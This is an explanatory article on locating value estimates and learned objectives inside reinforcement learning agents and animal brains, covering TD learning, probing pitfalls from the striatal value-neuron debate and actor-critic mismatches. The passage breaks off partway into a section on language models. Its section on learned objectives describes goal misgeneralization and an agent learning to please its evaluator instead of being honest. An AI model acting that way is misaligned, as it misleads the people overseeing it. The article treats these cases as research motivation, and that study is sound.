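# Locating learned objectives and value estimates inside reinforcement learning agents

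## Reward, value, plans and objectives in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest numerical score. The agent may control a robot, play a game or write text. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the agent scores well, but does not specify what the network computes to choose its actions. The network may estimate how well things are going, work out what an action will lead to before taking it, or pursue an objective, which may differ from the score. Researchers search trained networks for such estimates, plans and objectives. Neuroscientists have searched for the same things in animal brains for decades, and several of the tests used on networks come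 from neuroscience.

### States, rewards and values

A small robot moves through a building with a back room, a corridor, a doorway and, beyond the doorway, a charging dock. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which here is its location, and takes an *action*, forward or back. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that is 10 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. Reaching the dock ends the episode. The robot's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the robot has observed.

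Most reinforcement learning counts a reward for less the later it comes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The *state value* V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Let γ be 0.9 and let the robot always go forward. The doorway then has a value of 10, the corridor 9 and the back room 8.1. A robot that dawdles has lower values in the same building, since values belong to a policy as well as to a place. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed. In the corridor, going forward has an action value of 9, and going back has one of 7.29, because the robot loses two steps before it heads for the dock again.

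A new agent knows none of these numbers and has to estimate them. The usual method compares each estimate with the one a step later. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which neuroscientists call the *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The agent then adds a fraction η of δ to its old estimate: V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ.

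Suppose the robot's current estimates are 4 for the corridor and 8 for the doorway, and it moves from the corridor to the doorway. It receives no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2. With η at 0.25, the corridor's estimate rises from 4 to 4.8. The error is positive even without a reward because the doorway's discounted estimate, 7.2, is higher than the corridor's old estimate. One step later the robot reaches the dock, the episode ends, and δ = 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. After many episodes the estimates settle at 9 and 10, and both errors are zero, even on the step that delivers the reward. If somebody then unplugs the dock, the robot arrives and receives nothing, so the error is −10.

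### Three agents that store different things

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the common training methods by the functions they learn. This classification is useful for locating a value estimate inside an agent because it shows which methods must produce one and which only might.

A Q-learning agent stores action values. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives its error as δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions available in the new state. Apart from occasional random moves to explore, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Its value estimates are easy to find because they are the network's outputs, and its actions depend on them by construction. In the corridor, raising the value of "back" from 7.29 to 9.5 makes the robot turn round.

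REINFORCE trains only action tendencies. The network outputs a preference for each action, and a fixed formula turns the preferences into probabilities. After an episode, the training code adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action and shifts the weights in proportion to G times the gradient of ln π(a|s), so actions followed by a lot of reward become more likely. The preferences don't predict reward, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Preferences of 2 for forward and 0 for back give the robot an 88% chance of going forward, and so do preferences of 102 and 100. The training code computes G outside the agent. A REINFORCE network might still learn to compute something like a value in its inner layers if that helped it choose well, but the method doesn't require it.

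Returns vary a lot between episodes, which makes REINFORCE slow. Actor-critic methods are one remedy. The *actor* is a policy, as before, and the *critic* is a second output that training pushes towards the state value. In the simplest version, the weight change uses the TD error in place of G, so an action becomes more likely when things turn out better than the critic predicted. An actor-critic agent therefore certainly contains a value estimate, which makes its critic a good test case for methods meant to find one. However, the robot's actions don't depend on the critic's output, so deleting that output after training wouldn't change its behaviour.

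Actor-critic agents commonly use one network core to feed both the actor and the critic, as in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). The actor therefore has access to the information the critic needs, but the architecture alone does not show whether the actor uses it.

All three agents are *model-free*, meaning they choose by stored values or tendencies, without predicting what each action leads to. A *model-based* agent uses a model of the environment to predict the consequences of its options, and then evaluates those consequences. A plan here is a course of action whose consequences the agent has predicted before taking it. Carvalho and colleagues explain that when a route is blocked or a payoff changes, a model usually needs only a small local correction, whereas the stored values all along the route become outdated together and the agent has to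 relearn each of them.

The *successor representation* lies between the two: it is a stored prediction of which states the agent will visit later, with distant visits discounted. The agent computes value by multiplying the predicted visits to each state by that state's current reward and adding the results. For the robot in the corridor, the entry for the dock is 0.9 and the reward there is 10, so the value is 9. If the dock's reward is cut to 5, the value drops to 4.5 once the agent has learned the new reward, without any look-ahead. If the doorway is locked, however, the stored predictions are wrong until new experience corrects them. Such an agent can therefore look like a planner in a test that changes the reward but fail one that blocks the route.

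### The training algorithm and the algorithm that the network runs

The label "model-free" describes how a method such as REINFORCE changes a network's weights, not what the trained network does with them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well because somebody searched through possible designs, though the cap itself does no searching. A neural network may likewise be a bundle of reactions that training has selected, or it may run a search of its own, comparing possible actions against some criterion. The difference lies in the network's internal workings, and either kind of network can perform well.

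Meta-reinforcement learning is the clearest case of two algorithms in one system. It trains a network with memory on many related tasks until the network can learn a new one without further changes to its weights. Wang and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. They drew new probabilities for every episode of 100 pulls and fed the network its previous action, the reward that followed and the trial number. After 20,000 episodes of actor-critic training, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

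The network still learned within each episode, trying the levers and coming to favour the better one. Since its weights could not change, its activity must have held the record of which lever had given reward. The best-performing networks lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, but more than Gittins indices, the optimal method. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

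Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the algorithm that trains the network the outer loop and the learned algorithm the inner loop. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the inner loop can have "very different properties" from the algorithm that trained it, so model-free training could in principle produce a network that plans. It could also produce one that has only learned to recognise which of a familiar family of tasks it is facing. Beck and colleagues describe the whole meta-reinforcement learning problem in those terms, with the identity of the current task as a hidden state that the agent has to infer from what it observes.

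The bandit experiment also shows reward in two separate roles. During training, reward determines how the weights change. After training, the network receives reward as an observation and needs it to choose well. The robot in the corridor does not receive reward as an input, so once its weights are frozen, it would keep driving to the dock even if someone switched off the reward.

### The reward used in training and the objective learned

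Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of how an agent can earn full reward in training and still learn a different objective from the one intended. The agent learns to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same action at every step and earn the same reward, however much the agent trains on such mazes. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may travel just as skilfully to a red object.

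An agent's *learned objective* is what its own computations steer towards. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training reward, only on what the network has learned. The network may also have no objective. In the red-door mazes, a network that has stored a suitable turn for every type of junction would look just as purposeful as one with an objective.

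Turner goes further in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that a trained agent will probably not pursue reward as such. Selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or the only red object in sight. Turner later restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. Even there the conclusion needs care, because an actor-critic method from that family trained the bandit network, which chooses its levers by the reward it observes. The argument does establish that nobody can infer from the reward alone whether an agent has learned to pursue reward or something else.

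Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use would want to know which objective it learned, because the objectives that fit its observed behavior can lead to different behavior in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem in simple video games. It notes that an agent whose skills fail in a new setting risks only accidents, while one that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case with higher stakes. If training rewards answers that an evaluator approves, an agent may learn to predict the evaluator instead of learning to be honest. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, because the two policies give the same answers until they reach a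 question that the evaluator would get wrong.

More behavioural testing helps, and in the maze a single blue door might be enough. But the tester has to think of the right alternative beforehand, and redness is only one of many features that may have coincided with the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem particularly pressing for frontier systems because they go through several kinds of training in turn, from pre-training on text to reinforcement learning on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Because of these limits, researchers are interested in looking inside the agent.

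### Tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the agent, records the activity h and the true quantity (say, the state value) at each step, and fits a simple formula such as w·h + b to predict the quantity from the activity. The researcher keeps the network fixed and tests the probe on steps not used in the fitting. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists earlier uses of such linear probes to study planning in reinforcement learning agents, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for a navigating language model's representations of its surroundings and its plans. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activity, but the network may not use it. The probe may also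 have detected something else that is correlated with the chosen quantity. In the robot's building, value is a fixed function of the distance to the dock, so a network that tracked only distance would satisfy a value probe perfectly. To distinguish the two, a researcher could vary the dock's payoff between episodes and post it on a sign that the robot can see, since halving the payoff halves the value without changing the distance.

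An *ablation* switches off part of the network to see what changes, like a lesion in an animal. The researcher typically sets the activity of some units to zero, or to their average over many situations, and keeps the agent running. If the robot no longer finds the dock, those units helped it do so. They may not have carried value, though, since a robot will also miss the dock if it loses the units that process its camera image. If nothing changes, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

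*Activation editing* replaces activity with something chosen, rather than removing it. The researcher pauses the computation partway, overwrites or shifts the activity of certain units, and then lets the remaining layers run. In the building with the sign, one could record the supposed value units in an episode where the dock gives a reward of 10 and copy that activity into an episode where it gives no reward. If those units carry a value estimate that the robot acts on, the robot should now head for the dock anyway. This prediction is more specific than "something will go wrong", so confirming it provides stronger evidence. The main worry is that an edit can produce a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal running, and the agent's response may then reveal little about how it usually works.

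Neuroscience contributes three kinds of test that researchers can adapt to networks. In the first, experimenters record neurons while rewards arrive sooner, later or in larger amounts than an animal expects, and check whether the firing follows the reward prediction error. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, and experimenters check whether a reward reached by the unusual route affects the next choice as it would for a planner. In outcome devaluation, experimenters make an outcome worthless after training, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it has been pressing a lever to get. They then test whether the rat presses less, without providing any food during the test.

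## Identifying neurons that encode value, and two ways it has gone wrong

The most direct way to look for value estimates in a brain resembles probing a network. Experimenters record single neurons while an animal chooses between two actions, work out from its choices how much reward it should expect from each, and look for neurons whose firing follows those expectations. Many of these studies recorded from the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. By 2018 the field widely accepted that striatal neurons encode action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that every study offered as direct evidence for this had at least one of two flaws. Both flaws can also affect the same analysis of a trained network.

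### The regression recipe

A typical experiment gives a rat or a monkey a choice between two actions that yield a reward with different probabilities. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change without warning. In the version that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated, a session has four blocks in random order, each with its own pair of reward probabilities. In two of the blocks, action 2 yields a reward half the time, while action 1 does so 10% of the time in one block and 90% in the other. In the remaining two blocks, the actions swap roles. A block ends once the learner has picked the better action more than 14 times in 20 consecutive trials.

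The analysis starts by fitting a Q-learning model to the choices. Every trial ends with its outcome, so there is no later reward to discount, and the update for the chosen action i shrinks to

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + η(R − Qᵢ)

where η is again the fraction of the error added to the old estimate, and R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The value of the other action stays as it was. The model then converts the two values into a probability of choosing action 1:

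P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

β sets how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. With β at 2.5, a difference of 0.4 gives a 73% chance of taking the better action. The experimenter finds the η and β that make the animal's actual choices most probable, then reruns the model on the session's real choices and rewards to estimate both action values for every trial.

Next comes a regression for each neuron, with s(t) as the number of spikes it fired on trial t:

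s(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error

Dividing each coefficient by its estimated uncertainty gives a t-value. A t-value above 2 or below -2 counts as significant, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. The activity of a neuron that encodes the value of action 1 should not depend on the value of action 2, so a neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant. If both are significant with the same sign, the neuron counts as encoding state value, because its activity tracks the sum of the two values. If both are significant with opposite signs, it counts as a policy neuron, because its activity tracks the difference between the values, which drives the choice.

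Prominent studies that used this recipe reported that roughly 10 to 40% of striatal neurons were action-value neurons, depending on the significance threshold. The recipe can find such neurons when they exist. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rate depended on exactly one action value, the recipe identified 42% of them. Most of the others were missed because spiking is noisy.

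### Slow drift in both series

They then simulated 20,000 neurons unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate began at 2.5 spikes per second and rose or fell by a small random amount after every trial. The method classified 42% of these random-walk neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the little under 10% expected by chance.

Real neurons gave similar results when Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from unrelated experiments with the action values from their simulated sessions. Of 89 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey doing a different task, 36% were classified as action-value neurons. So were 23% of neurons recorded in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were played tones and made no choices.

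The test miscalculates uncertainty because it treats every trial as independent evidence. Action values change gradually as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift over minutes. Suppose an electrode slips halfway through a session and a neuron's recorded firing drops. If action 1 happened to be rewarded often in the first half and rarely in the second, the neuron's firing will correlate with that action's value across nearly 200 trials. The test then counts one coincidence as nearly 200 independent pieces of evidence.

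Running a longer experiment does not eliminate such coincidences. The test's estimate of uncertainty shrinks with every added trial, so a smaller coefficient counts as significant, but the added trials from a drifting neuron contain far less new evidence than their number suggests. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein increased the number of blocks from four to eight, the share of false action-value neurons did not fall. For a true random walk, theory predicts that this share should rise with more trials.

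Looking for large effects instead of merely significant ones also fails. In their reply to reviewers, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reported that action values explained more of the variation in their random-walk neurons than in their genuine value neurons.

Statisticians have known of the problem since 1926, when Udny Yule described a "nonsense correlation" between death rates and the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, who found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

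In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) measured how well the usual remedies work. He simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and separately generated a behavioural variable, which either switched between two values in blocks or also drifted. A standard regression showed a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

Most people who train probes guard against false positives with cross-validation, which fits a model on some trials and tests it on others. With randomly chosen test trials, it gave a false positive in 100% of Harris's simulations, because each test trial sat between training trials that were nearly identical to it. Testing on whole stretches of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54% of simulations with the block variable and 92% with the drifting one. When the model had to predict later trials from earlier ones, the rates fell to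 1% and 61%. A probe that does well on held-out steps from the same run may therefore not have found a real relationship.

### Comparing a session with other sessions

Harris argues that a claim of correlation between two time series is about what would happen across repetitions of the experiment, so one session, however long, counts as a single sample. If neural activity encodes value, it should match the values from its own session better than those from another session.

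Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein turned this requirement into a *permutation test*. They regress a neuron's spike counts on the action values from its own session, then on those from many other sessions, which cannot have influenced it. The t-values from the other sessions show how large a t-value the neuron produces by coincidence. The neuron passes only if the t-value from its own session falls in the extreme 5% of these. For a neuron whose firing drifts, the cut-off is therefore well beyond 2. In simulation, about 10% of random-walk neurons passed, the rate expected by chance from two tests, while the test still identified 29% of the true value neurons.

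The permutation test was applied to published recordings of 214 neurons from rats making choices for reward. The neurons were in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and in the neighbouring ventral pallidum. At a significance threshold of 1%, the standard regression classified 32% of them as action-value neurons, while the permutation test classified 3.6%. Two tests at that threshold would classify about 2% as action-value neurons by chance.

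That drop is weaker evidence against value neurons than it seems. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the scientists who made these recordings had also found little action-value coding there, and had suggested that it was not the main function of either structure. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not test the upper striatum, where reports of value neurons were stronger, because the raw data were not public. The test also missed 71% of genuine value neurons in simulation, although the standard method had already missed 58% of the same neurons. They showed beyond reasonable doubt that the earlier counts of significant neurons were poor evidence of value coding, but they explicitly do not claim that the striatum lacks action values.

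Some earlier researchers had tried to correct for drift by shuffling spike counts within blocks, adding the neuron's recent spike counts to the regression, or discarding neurons whose firing differed between two identical blocks. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tried each method on neurons unrelated to the task, and each still classified too many of them as action-value neurons. Any such correction requires an accurate model of how the neuron's firing drifts, which nobody has.

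The other solution changes the experiment. A coloured cue on each trial tells the animal which of the four pairs of reward probabilities applies, and the cues come in random order. The analyst then uses only the later trials, after the animal has learned, and regresses spikes on the probabilities themselves. These change abruptly from trial to trial, so a neuron whose firing drifts slowly won't track them. In simulation, the method identified 59% of value neurons and misidentified only 8.5% of random-walk neurons as value neurons, slightly below chance. Regressing on the *estimated* values would undermine the method, because those change gradually even when the cues are shuffled.

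### Neurons that follow the policy

The other flaw would remain even if every trial were independent. An animal could learn to prefer the better option without estimating what either is worth, as a REINFORCE agent does. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built a learner of this kind with a single adjustable number W, which sets the probability of choosing action 1:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

After each trial, W changes by η(2R − 1)(a − P(1)), where a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner becomes more likely to repeat a choice that was rewarded and less likely to repeat one that wasn't. It stores no value for either action, but it still completed the four blocks in 228 trials on average.

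A Q-learning model can still be fitted to this learner's choices, and the fit produces two series of "action values". Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then simulated neurons whose firing followed P(1) and applied the procedure to them. It classified 38% as action-value neurons and only 14% as policy neurons, although all of them were policy neurons.

The mistake is to read "not significant" as "not correlated". A policy neuron's firing rate rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, about equally. If noise in its spiking gives t-values of 2.3 for Q₁ and −1.7 for Q₂, only the first is significant, so the recipe classifies the neuron as encoding the value of action 1 and ignoring action 2. Yet the two relationships are nearly the same size, and the difference between them could easily be noise. A neuron needs two significant results to be classified as a policy neuron but only one to be classified as an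 action-value neuron, so noisy policy neurons tend to be mislabeled as action-value neurons.

Adding the animal's choice to the regression hardly helped, and 36% of policy neurons still passed. Each choice is only a yes-or-no sample from the underlying probability, so controlling for choice leaves much of the policy signal in place. Excluding every neuron that correlated with choice lowered the figure to 24%.

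A better test needs a quantity that is related to action values but not to the policy. The sum of the two values will do, provided that both vary equally. The covariance of Q₁ + Q₂ with Q₁ − Q₂ is the variance of Q₁ minus the variance of Q₂, which is zero when the variances match. The four pairs of reward probabilities have this property:

| Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
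| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum does not predict the difference. A pure policy neuron should follow only the difference, a state-value neuron only the sum, and an action-value neuron both. In the shuffled-cue design, requiring a neuron to follow both identified 32% of simulated value neurons, but also 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons. Because 5% of policy neurons pass this test, a brain area's neurons count as evidence only if clearly more than 5% of them pass.

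This works only if choice depends on the difference between the options' values. If an animal goes by their ratio, a policy neuron will correlate with the sum too. A reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggested a different test for an animal that picks option A 80% of the time when A is worth four times as much as B. The experimenter would set the values of A and B to 8 and 2 on some trials, 4 and 1 on others, and 4 and 4 on the rest. A neuron that encodes the value of A should fire twice as much when A is worth 8 as when it is worth 4. A policy neuron should fire equally on the first two kinds of trial, because the animal's preference is the same in both.

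### The reply from the recording laboratories

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their own recordings, including some of those under criticism. Their rats had run a T-shaped maze for water, with reward probabilities that changed about every 40 trials. The neurons came from three parts of the striatum, four frontal areas and the hippocampus, and the analysis covered the last two seconds before the rat was free to run left or right.

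Shin and colleagues first estimated how much drift would distort their own experiment by simulating neurons unrelated to the task. Some of each simulated neuron's activity carried over to the next trial, and they matched the carry-over between neighbouring trials to that of the real neurons. Standard regression wrongly identified just over 10% of the simulated neurons as value neurons, compared with an expected 5%. This inflation was far smaller than in the random-walk simulations, but the result offers only limited reassurance. Reviewers objected that matching neighbouring trials doesn't match slower drift, which is the kind that causes the false positives. Shin and colleagues replied that they had tried and failed to reproduce the full pattern of drift in their neurons, probably because the drift occurs on many timescales at once.

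Then they ran four tests that compare each neuron's real t-value with t-values from surrogate data. Two of the tests replace the behaviour. Session permutation takes it from other sessions, as before, while the *pseudosession* test generates it by running a learning model, fitted to the same animal, through new simulated sessions. The other two replace the neural activity using *phase randomisation*, which splits a neuron's spike counts into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its size, and adds them back together. The result drifts as much as the original activity but at different times. One of these two tests also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

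All four tests classified about 5% of the simulated task-free neurons as action-value neurons, which is the expected false-positive rate. On the real recordings, the pseudosession test and both versions of phase randomisation found significant numbers of action-value neurons in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. Session permutation gave lower counts, but they still exceeded chance in several areas, including the striatum, the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area just above the eyes.

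Shin and colleagues consider session permutation too strict for experiments like theirs. The better side switched at the start of every block and blocks had similar lengths, so any two sessions followed nearly the same timetable, either in step or exactly reversed. A neuron that encodes value will therefore also correlate with the values from other sessions, and its correlation with the values from its own session won't stand out. They think pseudosessions have the same problem, and conclude that phase randomisation is probably more accurate for block designs.

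Shin and colleagues are right that session permutation loses sensitivity, but phase randomisation, the test they prefer, is less reliable. It produced many false positives in Harris's simulations because it forces the end of each surrogate series to join up smoothly with its beginning. Real drift need not do this, and the altered series predicts behaviour less well than the original even when neither is related to behaviour. Harris's simulated neurons contained slow, step-like shifts, whereas those of Shin and colleagues had only short memories, which may explain why the method passed in one paper and failed in the other. Real neurons are probably closer to Harris's. The most persuasive results in the reply are therefore the ones that survived session permutation, because an overly strict test can miss real signals but does not create false ones.

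Newer data also support the conclusion that drift exaggerated the early counts of value neurons but does not fully explain the signals. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 5,109 neurons across the striatum of mice that turned a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their own dopamine neurons. Tested against null distributions that preserved slow drift, 20.2% of the neurons tracked action values. The share was 27.3% in the middle part of the upper striatum and 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens, the lowest of the four regions compared. The nucleus accumbens, where the signal had mostly vanished under the permutation test, is therefore a weak place to look for value neurons.

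The dispute about policy is less settled. Shin and colleagues tested whether their action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, as a stand-in for state value, or the difference, as a stand-in for policy. Depending on the brain area, 26 to 63% followed the sum and 13 to 43% the difference, with some following both. The sum was the stronger signal in every rat area. That counts against the idea that these neurons encode only policy, since a pure policy neuron should not respond to the sum, but it doesn't establish that they encode the values of individual actions. In several areas, including the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, the sum and the difference together were more prominent than the separate values. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas mix all these quantities, in proportions that vary from neuron to neuron.

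Shin and colleagues' reviewers doubted that the question has an answer in this form. Two action values can be computed from their sum and difference, and the reverse, so no linear regression can determine which pair a neuron represents. The editor asked Shin and colleagues to present this part as a narrow rebuttal of the earlier paper. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reasonably argue that the distinction still matters, because people cite action-value neurons as evidence that the brain computes values and chooses by comparing them, and a neuron that would look the same in a learner without values is not evidence for that.

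Such learners remain serious candidates. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted Q-learning, REINFORCE and actor-critic models to their mice's behavior. The models fitted about equally well and produced similar trial-by-trial quantities, so the 20.2% of neurons might track a policy variable instead of value. In a simpler task, where mice learned to prepare for an expected reward, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found that a REINFORCE-type learner described the behavior of nine mice better than a value learner did. Some researchers doubt that the brain computes value at all.

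### Controls for a trained network

The same method is easy to apply to artificial agents. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice and recurrent networks on the same two-option task, fitted reinforcement learning models to both, and reported action-value signals in both. Others have looked for value-related units in language models. Nonsense correlations can still arise in a network with frozen weights, even without slipping electrodes, thirst or boredom, because its memory units and the fitted values can both change slowly over an episode.

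Comparing runs with one another is the natural defence, and neuroscientists now use it routinely. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) used pseudosessions, and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) used session permutation. The comparison is also easy to make for a network, because a researcher can run an agent thousands of times. Harris puts the minimum at five sessions, since five can be matched up in 120 ways. Shin and colleagues had to generate their pseudosessions from a model of each rat, which may have left out slow changes in motivation, but a researcher studying a network can run the actual agent on freshly drawn rewards. Block lengths and starting sides should vary widely between runs, to avoid the shared timetable that weakened the test in rats.

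Runs should also come from one network at a fixed stage of training. Harris warns that pooling different animals can by itself create a correlation, for instance if the animals that perform better also yield better recordings. Pooling checkpoints from early and late in training could do the same, because reward and nearly everything inside the network change together as it learns.

Researchers should test a probe on entire runs it was not trained on, never on random steps from its training runs. If only one long run exists, Harris recommends a *linear shift* test, which compares the middle stretch of the value series with the activity recorded at the same time and at slightly earlier and later times. The simultaneous match must be stronger than nearly all the shifted ones. The test is safe only if one of the two series has no consistent trend over the run, which excludes many games in which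 the agent gets steadily closer to a goal.

Separating value from policy is harder, but researchers can read a network's action probabilities exactly at every step, rather than inferring them from choices as they must with animals. That makes the reviewer's design practical. One can search for pairs of situations in which the agent has the same action probabilities but expects different amounts of reward, and check whether the supposed value units respond differently to the two situations.

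Where such pairs are scarce, the researcher has to remove the policy's contribution statistically. Ordinary session permutation is not valid for this, because value, policy and activity all depend on one another within a run. Harris describes an approximate test for this case. For two runs i and j, the researcher subtracts from the activity in run i whatever a linear combination of both runs' policy series can explain, then compares how well the remainder matches the values from run i and those from run j. If the units encode only policy, the two matches should be equally good when averaged over many pairs. Because the subtraction is linear, a unit that responds nonlinearly to policy can still be mistaken for one that encodes value. Including both the action probabilities and the raw preferences behind them in the policy series would reduce that risk.

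Many policy neurons passed as value neurons because random spiking pushed one of their two real correlations below the significance threshold. Units in an artificial network, by contrast, often have no noise, so with enough steps almost every unit will correlate significantly with almost everything. Counting significant units then reveals very little, and researchers have to compare the sizes of the relationships instead.

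The easiest precaution is to run the entire analysis on a system where the answer is known. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein made their case with auditory neurons from anaesthetised rats and a learner that contained a single number. For a network, the equivalent controls are activity from an unrelated task and a simple policy learner trained on the same task as the agent. If either control yields as many "value units" as the agent, the agent's count is not evidence that it estimates value. If the agent yields more than both, it has a signal that follows value, but it may not use that signal when it acts.

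## Value estimates in trained networks

Finding a value estimate in a network does not show whether the network acts on it. A probe could read value equally well from a Q-learning agent, which chooses its actions by its value estimates, and from a trained actor-critic agent, which would behave the same without its critic.

### Values that the agent does not follow

Even a Q-learning agent can compute a value that makes no difference to its choices. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a Q-learning network that splits into two streams. One stream outputs a single value for the state, V(s). The other outputs an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which measures how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. The network then combines them:

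Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

For the robot in the corridor, the action values were 9 for going forward and 7.29 for going back. A dueling network could represent them as a state value of 8.145, plus 0.855 for forward and minus 0.855 for back. Setting the state value to zero changes the action values to 0.855 and −0.855. The robot still goes forward, because the state value shifts all the action values equally and the choice depends only on the differences between them.

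The value stream may also rely on different parts of the picture. In the racing game Enduro, a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, showed that the value stream was most sensitive to the road, and especially to the horizon, where new cars appear. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this among many explanations researchers have drawn from such maps, and argues that they are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

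Stronger evidence comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's actor and its critic. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the end of the level, not to the coin, and its highest values were for states in which the agent was touching the wall. But when the level allowed the agent to get past the wall, the actor kept running right, although anyone inferring the agent's objective from its critic would have expected it to stop.

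This mismatch could arise even though the critic had trained the actor, because "run right" and "reach the wall" required the same actions on every training level. Training therefore did nothing to make the actor's behavior beyond the wall consistent with the critic's value estimates there.

An actor and a critic can also need different information. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from the game Ninja, where two levels open with the same situation against different backgrounds, one black and one blue. The best first move is the same in both, but the values differ because value depends on the rest of the level, and a reward that comes sooner is worth more. The critic can therefore improve its predictions by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values, which is useless for choosing a move. The paper proposes training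 the policy and the value estimate in separate networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three actor-critic algorithms and found that the two networks specialise in different information about the environment when they are separated.

If the actor and critic share a network core, a value probe will probably succeed on that core because training the critic put the information there. Probing an actor that has its own network is more informative, since any value estimate in it must have arisen without a critic's training signal acting on the same weights.

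### Predicting a language model's success

Language models are a harder case because they have no value output to compare with. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched several of them for value estimates in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They treated a model solving a problem as a reinforcement learning agent. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Their discount factor is so close to 1 that a state's value is practically the probability that the model will answer correctly from there.

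They had a theoretical reason to expect such estimates. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the best policy satisfies

ln π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

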